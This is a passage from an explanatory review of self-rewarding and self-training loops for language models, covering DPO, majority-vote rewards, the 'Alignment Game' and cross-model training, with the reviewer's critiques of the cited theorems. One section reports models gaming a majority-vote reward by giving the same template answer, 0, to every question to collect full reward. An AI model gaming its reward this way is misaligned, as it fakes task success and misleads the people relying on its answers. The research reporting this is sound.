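In each round, the current model writes several answers to a prompt and then grades them in response to a second prompt. The next model trains on pairs of higher-graded and lower-graded answers using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the higher-graded answer relative to the other. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reproduces a grading prompt with a five-point scale. An answer earns one point for relevance, another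 for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for answering its basic elements in a useful way.

After three rounds of training, Yuan and colleagues' version of Llama 2 70B had become better at grading responses, and it outperformed Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard for following instructions. However, *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that existing self-rewarding methods performed poorly on mathematics. Three rounds from one starting model are also little evidence of where further rounds would eventually lead.

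### A theorem about initial uncertainty

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse a simplified loop in which the model's own log-probability replaces the written grade:

r_t(y) = log p_t(y)

An answer's reward increases with the model's probability of producing it. In each round, the current model generates n pairs of answers, and training fits the next model to the differences in reward, with a KL penalty for moving away from the current model. The new model's probabilities then determine the rewards for the next round.

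Fu and colleagues measure uncertainty by the policy condition number:

κ_t = average over prompts of 1/p_t(top answer)

For a single prompt with the shares of Start 1 or Start 2, κ_0 is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. A model that spreads its probability almost evenly over 1,000 answers has a κ_0 of nearly 1,000. κ_0 can be much higher when answers are long. If the top answer has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, κ_0 is about 37,600.

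A high κ_0 can make a single round unreliable. Fu and colleagues count a round as a failure on a prompt if the new model gives its own top answer a probability of one half or less. They prove that for any self-rewarding algorithm, there is a hard case in which the failure rate is at least of the order of

√(κ_0 · log|Π| / n)

where |Π| is the number of models that training can choose from. If κ_0 is about as large as n, more careful training on the same samples cannot remove the problem.

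Low confidence can also cause greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, to miss the model's most probable answer. Suppose 60 percent of a model's answers begin with one word and split evenly among three continuations, while the other 40 percent are identical and begin with a different word. Greedy decoding picks the more common first word and produces an answer with a probability of 20 percent, although another answer has a probability of 40 percent.

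For T rounds, Fu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the share of prompts for which the final model gives its own top answer a probability of at most 1 − δ. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the limit is

(1/(γδ√n)) · [1/√c + √κ_0 / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

Only the last term contains κ_0, and that term shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. If n is 10,000 and c is 0.6, each additional round divides it by about nine.

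The result depends on several assumptions:

- **Minimum confidence:** c is the lowest probability that any model in the loop gives to its top answer on any prompt, and it must be above zero.
- **Margin:** γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the runner-up, over all prompts and rounds. It must also be above zero, which rules out ties.
- **Realizability:** the set of models that training can choose from includes the exact optimum.
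- **Step size:** β, which sets the strength of the KL penalty, is at most of the order of 1/√n.

The definition of c weakens the claim about forgetting because it includes the starting model, which makes 1/c at least as large as κ_0. The term with κ_0 therefore never exceeds the permanent term 1/√c, even when T is 1. In the running example, both equal 1.29 after one round, so all later forgetting can at most halve the limit. Fu and colleagues discuss starting models for which κ_0 dominates, and they derive that overcoming this takes a number of rounds proportional to log(cκ_0). But cκ_0 is at most 1 by their definition, so that number is never positive. Leaving the starting model out of c would avoid the problem, but the theorem would then have to assume that every later model is reasonably confident, which is part of what it is meant to explain.

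### Why the initial favourite wins

The theorem concerns the final model's confidence in its own top answer. A model that is certain of any answer satisfies it, even if that answer is wrong.

The exact solution of each round shows which answer wins. It raises every probability to a power m above one and rescales:

p_(t+1)(y) ∝ p_t(y)^m

Fu and colleagues use β in two opposite ways, which give different formulas for m. Their stated objective multiplies the KL penalty by 1/β, so m = 1 + β. Their training loss and proof correspond to multiplying it by β, so m = 1 + 1/β. Both formulas give m = 2 when β = 1. The table below is not in their paper, but it follows from these definitions with m = 2 and unlimited samples.

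| Round | Start 1: A, B, C | Start 2: A, B, C | κ_t for both | Distance between the loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 | 0.200, 0.600, 0.200 | 1.67 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.818, 0.091, 0.091 | 0.091, 0.818, 0.091 | 1.22 | 0.727 |
| 2 | 0.976, 0.012, 0.012 | 0.012, 0.976, 0.012 | 1.02 | 0.964 |
| Limit | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |

The initial uncertainty disappears from both loops, but the distance between them grows to its largest possible value. The loop therefore depends on its starting model, and κ_t cannot show this because it is the same for both starts in every round.

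With a fixed external reward, a better output eventually overtakes a more common one. In Fu and colleagues' loop, however, each round multiplies the log-odds between two outputs by m, so the output that starts out more likely stays more likely. The reward weights of the running example have no effect, because the reward depends only on the model's own probabilities. A model that began with probability 0.6 on C, the clumsier phrasing, would end up producing only C.

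Each output thus has its own basin of attraction, the set of starting models in which it is the unique favourite. Two models with shares of 0.41, 0.39, 0.20 and 0.39, 0.41, 0.20 are only 0.02 apart, but they lie in different basins. After seven rounds with m = 2, each model's favourite leads the runner-up by about 600 to 1.

Fu and colleagues' proof contains the same mechanism. One step limits how often the new model gives the previous model's top answer a probability of at most 1 − δ. Whenever the new model gives that answer a probability above one half, it is also the new model's top answer. The proof thus establishes that confidence grows by showing that most top answers stay the same from one model to the next.

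The small β in the theorem makes this happen quickly. If n is 10,000 and β is 1/√n, or 0.01, the version of β used in the proof gives m = 101. A single exact round would then turn odds of 3 to 1 into odds of 3^101 to 1.

Fu and colleagues argue that exponential forgetting fits experiments in which performance rises quickly and then levels off, but training loops that end up favouring different outputs can produce the same curve.

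### How another answer can overtake the favourite

The order can change if the judge has information that the generator does not use. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) discuss tasks with a generation-verification gap, where finding a correct solution is harder than checking one. If a model with the shares of Start 1 consistently gives B twice the weight of A when grading, then in very large pools B's odds against A double each round, from 1:3 to 4:3 after two rounds. The starting model still matters because it supplies the grades, but its ability to recognise a good answer affects the outcome more than its initial tendency to produce one.

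*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested self-checking on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Two small base models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family wrote solutions and judged whether they were correct. Both reached higher accuracy than with a reward based on confidence. The accuracy of their self-assigned rewards fell around step 200, then recovered and stabilised above 0.5, while the true success rate kept rising.

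An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model improved from above 60 percent to over 80 percent. It succeeded with both judging prompts that He and colleagues tried, while the base version succeeded with only one. Whether self-checking helps therefore depends partly on the abilities the model starts with.

Sampling error can also let the less likely answer win a close majority vote. Suppose a model gives two possible answers to a question and treats the majority answer among nine attempts as correct. An answer it gives 25 percent of the time wins about 5 percent of votes, and one it gives 45 percent of the time wins about 38 percent. If training then raises the winning answer's probability, an early win for the less likely answer makes it more likely to win again. As with drift, the starting probabilities then affect only the odds of each outcome.

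Fu and colleagues' result is weak near a tie because it contains the factor 1/γ. For Start 1, γ is log 3, or about 1.10. For initial shares of 0.41, 0.39 and 0.20, γ is at most about 0.05, so 1/γ is at least 22 times as large.

### Majority votes and confidence as rewards

In self-training by majority vote, the model generates several solutions to a problem, and each solution that ends in the most common answer receives a reward of 1. He et al. prove that the loop converges to the starting model restricted to solutions with the initial majority answer, as it would under a fixed pass/fail check that accepted only that answer. But the proof assumes rather than shows that the majority answer never changes. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) similarly derives that the probability of the model's top answer approaches 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

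This process can still improve accuracy a great deal. If the correct answer starts with a probability of 0.4 and every other answer is less likely, the model's accuracy rises from 40 percent to 100 percent in the limit. If a wrong answer starts as the most likely, accuracy falls to zero instead.

He and colleagues tested this sharpening by training a small Qwen3 model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems for 100 epochs. The reward was the average log-probability per token, similar to the reward in Fu and colleagues' theory. On 22 problems, the greedy answer was either correct both before and after training or wrong both times. Of the other three, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. This measure misses any change from one wrong answer to another, so it may understate how often the greedy answer changed. In the two corrected cases, the sampled solution with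 the highest reward was usually correct during training, so training may have strengthened a preference that greedy decoding had initially missed.

Shafayat and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on many problems at once, with 32 attempts per problem in each voting round. At its best, the trained model was about twice as accurate as the original on three unseen sets of competition problems. With two of the three training sets, training on majority votes essentially matched the peak accuracy of training on correct answers. With DAPO, a collection of 17,398 problems, it reached about 75 percent of the final performance of training on correct answers. Its accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed.

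### Shared weights can repair answers or erase them

Some majority votes that start out wrong become correct during training. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, attribute this to the weights that all problems share, which a theory that treats each problem separately cannot capture. They found that when the batch is large, a problem's own training signal accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that problem. The other problems in the batch can push the model towards the right answer even when the vote on that problem is wrong.

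They trained the model Qwen3-4B-Base with majority votes on batches of 256 problems. Of 134 hard problems outside the training set, 66 had a wrong majority answer at the start. After 20 steps, 13 of these had a correct one, about three times as many as random variation between samples would produce. He and colleagues' 25 runs each used a single problem, so this kind of correction could not happen during training. But when He and colleagues trained on six problems separately, with mostly wrong answers receiving the highest reward, the model's answers to two unseen problems still changed from wrong to right.

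Wrong votes matter much more if they push the weights in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues found, on another Qwen3 model, that randomly reversing 20 percent of the correct labels left the expected direction of training unchanged. When they reversed the same fraction according to response length, the cosine between the resulting direction and the correct one fell to 0.29, where 1 would mean the directions were identical. They expect self-generated labels to fail when errors recur across many problems, as with widespread misconceptions. The starting model's influence may therefore last longer through such shared biases than through isolated mistakes.

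Training on correct answers still worked better than training on majority votes. On a set of 500 problems, the share for which the model's majority answer was correct rose from 74.7 to 77.2 percent after 20 steps with majority votes, and to 84.5 percent after 20 steps with correct answers. Twenty steps is far fewer than the hundreds after which Shafayat and colleagues saw accuracy collapse.

The collapse does more than sharpen the model's favourite answer to each problem. Under majority voting, a model can earn the full reward on every problem by always giving the same answer, which Shafayat and colleagues identify as an optimal solution. After the collapse, their model produced nearly random text followed by a template answer that hardly depended on the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports two examples from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps. The model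 worked out the correct results for a problem about a sugar solution and another about a rotating wheel, but gave 0 as its final answer to both. Each response received the full reward because all the other attempts also ended in 0. This collapse erases the starting model's separate favourites, although the starting model may still influence which template answer the model settles on.

The problem is widespread in experiments with Qwen models. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that three of them declined sharply under majority voting. He and colleagues tuned five rewards based on votes or confidence, and nearly all settings eventually reduced performance. Even their most stable setup collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of a whole answer led to very short answers, because every additional token lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty about the next token (low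 entropy) led to repetitive text.

Over 600 steps, the model trained by He and colleagues remained stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. In one run, they chose 32 problems for which the model's initial majority answer was almost always wrong. The model became confident in wrong answers to these problems, yet its accuracy on two other test sets improved. The researchers suggest that small datasets change the model only locally, leaving most of its general abilities intact.

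They also compared seven starting models, counting a model as collapsed once the accuracy of its self-assigned rewards fell below 1 percent. With settings chosen to speed up the process, the models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. Those that lasted longer generally also gained more from ordinary training with correct answers. The starting model thus strongly affected when collapse occurred, but the models differed in family and earlier training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of their initial answer preferences.

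## What changes when several parties or several models steer the loop?

Adding a second party changes which outputs survive selection, but the starting model still sets the proportions of surviving outputs that the combined selection treats equally. If the parties disagree, the loop can end at one party's favourite, a compromise or a mixture, depending on how it combines their choices. When several models train on one another's outputs, each model's end state can depend on all the starting models, unless real data keep coming in.

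### The Alignment Game

Falahati and colleagues study a loop that they call the Alignment Game, in which two parties select in turn. The Owner develops the model, and the Public uses it. Each round has four steps:

1. The Owner draws a pool of outputs from a public dataset and selects from it by Luce's choice rule, using the Owner's reward r_O.
2. The next model trains on the selected outputs.
3. The Public draws a pool from the new model and selects by the same rule with its own reward r_P, for example by sharing or upvoting.
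4. The Public's picks join the public dataset, from which the Owner selects in the next round.

Let A_O be the set of outputs that the Owner rates highest and A_P the set that the Public rates highest. Which outputs survive depends on how these sets overlap.

| Favourites of the two parties | Surviving outputs, according to Falahati and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Identical | The shared favourites |
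| Partly overlapping | Only the outputs in both sets |
| Disjoint | The outputs in A_O that the Public likes best |

In all three cases, the surviving outputs keep their starting proportions, as they do with a single judge. If both parties have the preferences of the running example, the second selection speeds up the loss of C but leaves both limits unchanged. In very large pools, C's share falls from 0.2 to 0.059 in the first round, compared with 0.111 under one judge.

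Falahati and colleagues call this case a consensus trap and suggest that some disagreement may be necessary to keep outputs varied. In the limits they derive, however, disagreement can reduce variety. If the Owner rates A and B highest and the Public rates only A highest, only A survives, whereas full agreement on A and B would have kept both.

### Which output wins when the parties disagree?

The limit for disjoint favourites gives the Owner far more power than the Public, and Falahati and colleagues attribute this to the Owner moving first. However, the update rule that they analyse does not produce this limit. They assume that the new model reproduces the Owner's selection exactly:

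p_(t+1)(x) = p_t(x) · H_O(x)

Here H_O is the selection factor for the Owner's reward. The update does not include the Public's reward, so repeating it gives the single-judge loop, which ends at p_0 restricted to A_O whatever the Public prefers. This endpoint contradicts the stated limit for overlapping favourites, unless the Public also rates all of the Owner's favourites highest. It matches the limit for disjoint favourites only if the Public rates all outputs in A_O equally.

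Suppose instead that both selections affect the next round. In very large pools, the Owner's selection multiplies the odds between two outputs by the ratio of their Owner weights, and the Public's selection multiplies them by the ratio of their Public weights. Together,

p_(t+1)(x) ∝ p_t(x) · e^(r_O(x) + r_P(x))

Multiplication gives the same result in either order, so the order in which the parties act doesn't matter. In the long run, only the outputs with the highest summed reward remain, in their starting proportions. Any favourites the parties share have the highest sum, so the stated limits for identical and overlapping favourites are correct. The stated limit for disjoint favourites is wrong, as an example with three outputs shows.

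| Output | Owner's weight | Public's weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Y | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Z | 3 | 3 | 9 |

X is the Owner's only favourite and Y is the Public's, so by the theorem, only X should survive. But the product is highest for Z, which both parties like nearly as much as their favourites. The two update rules give the following results from equal starting shares.

| Rule | X, Y, Z after one round | X, Y, Z after five rounds | Limit |
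|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's selection only | 0.500, 0.125, 0.375 | 0.808, 0.001, 0.192 | Only X |
| Both selections, in either order | 0.235, 0.235, 0.529 | 0.017, 0.017, 0.966 | Only Z |

If the loop keeps its old data, as the fourth step of the game does, Z still displaces X and Y, but more slowly. When every round adds a batch of the Public's picks of the same size, and once Z dominates, X's share falls only about 46-fold as the dataset grows a thousandfold. The exponential speeds in the theorems fit a loop that discards its old data.

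The Owner would have the power that the theorem describes if the Public's selection weakened over time but its total effect kept growing without limit, though nothing in the four steps weakens it in this way. Suppose that in round t the Public's reward counts only 1/t as much as the Owner's. After t rounds, the Owner's preferences have counted t times and the Public's about log t times. Any difference in the Owner's reward eventually outweighs the Public's preferences, which still decide between outputs that the Owner likes equally.

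Moving first can still help when pools are small. Suppose that X and Y are the only outputs and that both parties choose from pools of two. The Owner picks X over Y four times in five, and the Public does the reverse. When an output is rare, selection by the party that prefers it multiplies its share by 1.6, and selection by the other party multiplies it by 0.4, so it loses 36 percent of its share in a full round. One output therefore takes over completely. X wins from any starting share above about 43 percent if the Owner goes first, but needs more than about 57 percent if the Public does. Between these values, the party that goes first gets the output it prefers.

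Going first adds one selection from the starting model before the regular alternation begins. From a balanced start, that extra selection is enough to move the model into the basin of attraction of the first party's favourite, so the advantage of moving first is, in this case, a form of dependence on the start. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Recursive Retraining of Generative Models*, a master's thesis that covers the same game, Falahati (2026) concludes that the order of selection is critical in general. The calculation supports this for small pools, but not for very large ones.

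In the loop with both selections, the Owner can gain by misreporting its preferences, although Falahati and colleagues state that neither party can. If the Owner selects as though X had a weight of 10 instead of 4, the product for X rises to 10, which exceeds Z's 9, and the loop ends at X, the Owner's true favourite. Under the limits that they state, the Owner gains nothing by misreporting, because it always gets a top-rated output anyway.

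### Does the impossibility theorem force a choice?

The central theorem of the Alignment Game applies whenever the two parties' sets of favourites differ. According to Falahati and colleagues, the loop cannot then meet these three conditions at once:

- Full coverage: the outputs that only the Owner rates highest keep a probability that stays above zero, and so do those that only the Public rates highest.
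- Symmetric influence: the limit stays the same if the parties swap preferences.
- Initial Distribution Independence: all starting models with full support lead to the same limit.

In the limits that Falahati and colleagues state, full coverage fails whenever the favourites differ. If the favourites overlap, every output outside the overlap disappears, and if they are disjoint, the Public's favourites disappear. The theorem would therefore remain true without its other two conditions. Falahati and colleagues conclude that designers must choose between accepting less variety, unequal influence or a lasting effect of the start, but the limits don't offer that choice, because accepting either of the last two would not improve coverage.

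The other two conditions can also hold together. If the parties share exactly one favourite output, the loop ends at that output whatever the starting model, and swapping the parties does not change the result.

The theorem is more informative about the loop that multiplies both selections. Without Z, the products for X and Y tie at 4, so both outputs survive in their starting ratio. The loop then has full coverage and treats the parties symmetrically, but its limit depends on the starting model. More generally, full coverage in very large pools requires some favourite of the Owner to tie with some favourite of the Public in summed reward. Tied outputs keep their starting ratio, so this loop cannot have both full coverage and independence from the starting model. Symmetry does not cause this conflict, because a sum is the same in either order.

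According to a related theorem on the order of selection, an asymmetric sequential mechanism cannot combine three properties: the same outcome in either order, a unique outcome from every start, and Pareto optimality (no other distribution would benefit one party without harming the other). The example with X, Y and Z has all three when the pools are very large and both selections are used. Every start that includes Z leads to Z in either order, and since Z has the highest summed reward, any gain for one party is a loss for the other. The theorem can therefore hold only if "asymmetric" excludes loops like this one. In that case, it assumes that the order matters instead of proving it.

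### The Alignment Game experiments

Falahati and colleagues ran the game with points in a plane and with short texts. In the first experiment, each party gave a reward of 1 to points inside its own circle of radius 1. The reward dropped to 0 at the edge and fell by 2 for every unit of distance beyond it. The dataset started with 1,000 points spread evenly over a square. In each of 100 iterations, the Owner selected 100 points. A Gaussian mixture model (a combination of bell-shaped clusters) then learned from them and generated 200 new ones, and the Public chose 50 of those to add to the dataset.

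The points gathered inside the shared circle when the circles were identical, and in the overlap when they overlapped. Falahati and colleagues report that when the centres were three units apart and the circles did not overlap, the points ended in the part of the Owner's circle that the Public preferred, as their theorem predicts.

The third layout is a weak test of whether the Owner prevails over a compromise. The facing edges of the circles have exactly the same summed reward, and the points halfway between them have a lower one, so no output corresponds to Z. The run was also short for testing a theory about long-run behavior. If the dataset kept everything, the original points still made up a sixth of it after 100 iterations.

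In the text experiment, the parties selected sentences by length, and their preferred lengths could differ. The Owner selected 1,000 sentences, initially from a pool of 10,000 in WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, trained on them for two epochs and produced 2,000 responses, of which the Public kept 1,000. When both parties wanted exactly four words, the average length reached four within ten iterations.

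The result for disjoint preferences is hard to interpret because the article gives two versions of the Owner's preferred range, three or four words in a figure caption and one to three words in the main text. The Public prefers five or six words in both. The average length first moved towards three or four words and eventually settled at about four. If the caption is correct, four is the Owner-approved length closest to the Public's range, as the theorem predicts. If the main text is correct, four lies between the two ranges and looks like a compromise.

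Neither experiment varied the starting distribution. They test which outputs survive, but they do not show whether the survivors keep their starting proportions.

### Alternating between conflicting preferences

A loop can also combine two preferences by choosing one of them at random for each selection. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, apply reward r_1 with probability q and reward r_2 otherwise. The value of q could reflect the relative size of two user groups or a developer's decision about how much influence each should have. In very large pools, the update is

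p_(t+1)(x) = p_t(x) · [q · e^(r_1(x)) / W_1 + (1 − q) · e^(r_2(x)) / W_2]

where W_1 and W_2 are the current model's average weights under the two rewards. The selections now add up instead of multiplying, which protects each group's favourite. As X becomes rare, the average weight under the first reward falls, so X stands out more whenever that reward applies. If only X and Y exist, with the same weights as before, the share of X approaches (5q − 1)/3 for any q between 0.2 and 0.8. With q = 0.5, both outputs end with a share of 0.5, whichever was more common at the start.

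This example meets all three conditions of the impossibility theorem. It has full coverage, treats the parties symmetrically, and has the same limit for every starting model that can produce both outputs. Falahati and colleagues therefore claim too much in the abstract of the Alignment Game paper when they say that no loop based on this choice rule can meet all three.

For more complicated outputs, the analysis of the alternating loop rests on the outputs that are nearly the best under each reward. It assumes that these two regions don't overlap, that the starting model gives both of them positive probability, and that every output outside them loses share in every round. The main remaining question is how much each reward favours the other group's region, which Falahati and colleagues call leakage. They bound the final share a of the first region by

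(q − κ_1) / (1 − κ_1) ≤ a ≤ q / (1 − κ_2)

if that share converges. Here κ_1 limits the weight of the second region relative to the first under reward r_1, and κ_2 is the corresponding limit under r_2. Both are 1/4 in the example with X and Y, so the share must lie between 1/3 and 2/3 when q is 0.5. As leakage disappears, both bounds approach q.

The starting model therefore has little influence on how probability divides between the groups' favourites, but it can permanently affect the proportions of outputs within each region. If both rewards are constant within a region, the outputs there keep their starting ratios, as tied outputs do under one judge.

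The running example shows both effects. Suppose the original judge alternates equally with a judge whose weights for A, B and C are 1, 1 and 2. The leakage is then too large for Falahati and colleagues' bounds to exclude any outcome, but the limits can be calculated exactly for very large pools.

| | Start 1: A, B, C | Start 2: A, B, C | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting shares | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 | 0.200, 0.600, 0.200 | 0.400 |
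| Limit with the original judge alone | 0.750, 0.250, 0 | 0.250, 0.750, 0 | 0.500 |
| Limit with alternating judges | 0.375, 0.125, 0.500 | 0.125, 0.375, 0.500 | 0.250 |

With the second judge, C rises to half of all outputs from either starting model, but A and B split the other half in the same ratio they started with.

For a finite list of outputs, it is possible to show that nothing else about the start matters in very large pools. The update is the same as a standard statistical procedure for estimating the proportions of a mixture, the expectation–maximisation algorithm. It never lowers the quantity

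q · log W_1 + (1 − q) · log W_2

This quantity has no local peaks below its highest value, so the loop cannot get stuck in a separate basin of attraction. The starting model affects the limit only if several distributions reach the same maximum, as with A and B.

Small pools change the result. With pools of two, whether X gains or loses share in a loop with Y depends only on how often X wins their direct comparisons, averaged over both judges. With q = 0.5, X wins exactly half of them, so every starting ratio persists. With q = 0.6, X wins 56 percent and takes over completely, whereas in very large pools it would end with a share of two-thirds. Falahati and colleagues show that the selection factors approach their large-pool values as pools grow, but this does not prevent a takeover in pools of two.

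A compromise output, Z, can also displace both favourites, X and Y, if both parties find it acceptable. An equal mixture of X and Y has an average weight of 2.5 under each reward. In very large pools, Z displaces this mixture if both parties give Z a weight above 2.5, as they do in the original example. The assumption that all other outputs lose share excludes this case. When the two parties select one after the other, Z needs only a weight above 2 to win.

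Falahati and colleagues interpret the mixture as a Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for dividing a gain between two parties. Each party's gain is the average reward above what it would get if the other's favourites were the only outputs. The formula maximises

(gain of party 1)^q · (gain of party 2)^(1 − q)

In a mixture of X and Y, the first party's gain is proportional to X's share and the second party's is proportional to Y's share, so the product is highest when X's share is q.

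This comparison leaves out compromises. Suppose both parties give Z a weight of 2.2, or a reward of 0.79. Equal shares of X and Y give each party an average reward of only 0.69, so both would be better off with Z. The loop still ends at the mixture of X and Y, because its average weight is 2.5, which is higher than 2.2. A party can therefore keep its influence, with its favourites appearing half of the time, without getting the outcome it would prefer overall.

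In experiments with two-dimensional data, alternating rewards kept points near both optima when the optima were far enough apart. When the distance between them fell to about 2, the points gathered in a compromise region. In a similar experiment, where GPT-2 was rewarded for two different response lengths, the lengths stayed more varied when the targets were further apart.

Falahati and colleagues also repeated Ferbach and colleagues' setup with CIFAR-10 images, using rewards for different image classes. As the number of equally weighted preferences rose from two to five, variety increased and the Fréchet inception distance fell from 77.6 to 35.9. In a run with unequal weights (q = 0.3), the entropy of the class distribution, a measure of its spread, was only 0.036, compared with about 0.61 for two classes with shares of 0.3 and 0.7. Nearly all images therefore belonged to one class, whereas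 theory predicts that the minority preference receives roughly its share q when leakage is small and pools are large.

Pools of two would produce such a collapse, but the experiment generated 20 images for every one it kept. The cause could instead lie in the generator or the classifier. Every run began with a generator trained on the same real images, so the results don't show how a different starting generator would have affected the mixture.

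### Models that train on one another's outputs

Several models can influence one another even if nobody selects among their outputs. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) consider developers who each have private data and share a public dataset. In every generation, the developers' models contribute equal amounts of text to a common pool, such as the web. Each developer then trains on its original real data and a sample from the pool.

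Suppose Start 1 and Start 2 are two such models, all training data come from the pool, and samples are unlimited. After one generation, both models have shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The distance between them is zero from then on, but the outcome still depends on where the loop started, because the shared result is the average of the two starting models. Replacing either developer's first model would change the final output of both.

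Real data can remove this dependence. Suppose that half of each training set comes from the pool and half from the developer's own real data, which have the same shares as its starting model. One model then approaches shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the other approaches 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so they become more alike but not identical. Swapping the starting models while each developer keeps its own real data would not change these limits.

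Vu and colleagues prove a similar result for linear regression. For a fixed mix of data, the average estimates after t generations depend on the original data through the matrix

M_t = Q^t · P_0 + (I + Q + … + Q^(t−1)) · P

P_0 turns the original data into the starting models, P describes how those data influence each generation anew, and Q describes how much the previous models contribute through the pool. If repeated multiplication by Q shrinks every vector towards zero, the first term disappears and the starting models have no lasting effect. The original data still determine the limit through the second term. If all training data are synthetic, the variance of the estimates grows with every generation and the loop does not converge.

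The exchange can benefit developers whose data have gaps. Vu and colleagues show that a model can learn coefficients from other models' outputs even if its own developer's data are insufficient to estimate them. They assume that the same coefficients are correct for every developer. In a simulation of four models, overall accuracy was highest when half the data were synthetic, a quarter were real private data and a quarter were real public data.

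Vu and colleagues tested the idea with OPT-350m and two sizes of Llama 3.2, all small language models from Meta. In the experiments with two models, one model's private data consisted of science questions and the other's of school mathematics problems. The shared public data was text from books. The table shows the results for OPT-350m after 15 generations. A lower loss means better predictions.

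| Synthetic share | Science model's loss on mathematics | Mathematics model's loss on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

When half the training data was synthetic, the science model learned a great deal about mathematics from the mathematics model's outputs, and the mathematics model lost none of its own ability. When all the data was synthetic, the mathematics model got worse at its own task.

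The models also became more alike. Vu and colleagues measured how similar the outputs of two Llama models were, on a scale with a maximum of 1. On the science questions, similarity rose from 0.73 to 0.88 when half the data was synthetic but fell to 0.70 without any exchange. On the public text, similarity rose even without synthetic data, which is consistent with both models continuing to train on the same books.

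As the example of Start 1 and Start 2 shows, rising similarity between models does not indicate whether their common behaviour depends on the starting models. Testing for that dependence would require changing one of the starting models while keeping all the real data fixed.

Selection adds another connection between models. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* describes pairs in which one model's output can serve as the other's input, such as a model that captions images and one that generates images from captions. Each trains on a mixture of real data and both user-selected and unselected synthetic data. The models can update together or in turn.

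The convergence theorem depends on a property called distribution sensitivity, written ε, which limits how much the training data change when the models' parameters change. If both models have the same characteristics, the condition simplifies to

κ = 3s / (1 − s) < 1, where s = L · ε / γ

The constant γ measures how sharply the training loss curves around its minimum, and L limits how much the loss's gradient changes when the data change. The condition holds when s is below 1/4. If s is 0.1, then κ is 1/3, and each round cuts the pair's distance from its endpoint to at most a third of what it was. The pair reaches the same endpoint wherever it starts and whatever the order of updates. More real data reduce ε, which makes the condition easier to meet. But the theorem assumes a training loss with a single minimum, which neural networks generally do not have.

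At this common endpoint, more human selection can make a model less satisfactory to its own users. Their choices usually help the model directly, but they also change the data used to train the other model, whose outputs are then used to train the first. For example, if users consistently choose short captions, the image generator may learn from captions that omit important details. Its images could then be worse training material for the captioning model. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* shows that such feedback can weaken or even reverse the benefit of selection. Noisy or hostile selection can also disrupt alignment.

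## What happens in experiments that change the starting model, and how can a loop be tested?

Changing the starting model can affect how much a model gains from training on its own outputs, which habits survive that training, and which traits pass to its successors. Most experiments that show this cover only one round or one training run, so they cannot establish a long-run limit. In one experiment that followed a trait for ten generations, most of the trait faded, but the data do not show whether the rest would eventually disappear. To answer that question for any loop, researchers need several runs from each of several starting models, over enough generations to see whether the gap between the starting models' results closes.

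### Two models with the same initial score

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on the number puzzle Countdown. Both started with similarly low scores and received the same reinforcement learning for 250 steps. Qwen reached about 60 percent accuracy and Llama about 30 percent.

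Models from different families differ in many ways, so this comparison alone cannot show the cause. Gandhi and colleagues suspected that four habits explained the difference: checking intermediate results, abandoning an approach that fails (backtracking), setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama. To test this explanation, the researchers gave Llama extra training, which they call priming, before repeating the reinforcement learning.

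| Llama's extra training | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Countdown solutions that show the habits | Matches or exceeds Qwen |
| Solutions that show the habits but reach wrong answers | Same as with correct answers |
| Empty reasoning, or placeholder text of the same length | About 30–35% |
| Mathematical web text rich in the habits | Comparable to Qwen |
| Mathematical web text with few of the habits | Limited improvement |

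The controls make the habits a more likely cause than longer answers or exposure to correct solutions. This fits the theory that selection by a fixed judge can only amplify what a model already produces. However, the unprimed Llama might have acquired the habits with more than four attempts per puzzle or more than 250 training steps. The experiment shows that the starting model affects the result of one training run of this length, but it doesn't show that the difference is permanent.

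Whether a habit survived also depended on which other habits the starting model had. When the priming data contained all four, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and checking, while subgoals and backward reasoning declined. Subgoals and backward reasoning each persisted when the priming data combined them with backtracking alone.

### Similar starting shares, opposite outcomes

Researchers have more control over a starting model if they pretrain it themselves. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 150 million and one billion parameters on mathematical text that included worked solutions in up to three recognisable formats. TinyGSM solutions are short Python functions, OpenMathInstruct1 solutions contain code between special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 solutions use ordinary language. The models then went through one run of reinforcement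 learning on school mathematics problems, with a pass/fail reward.

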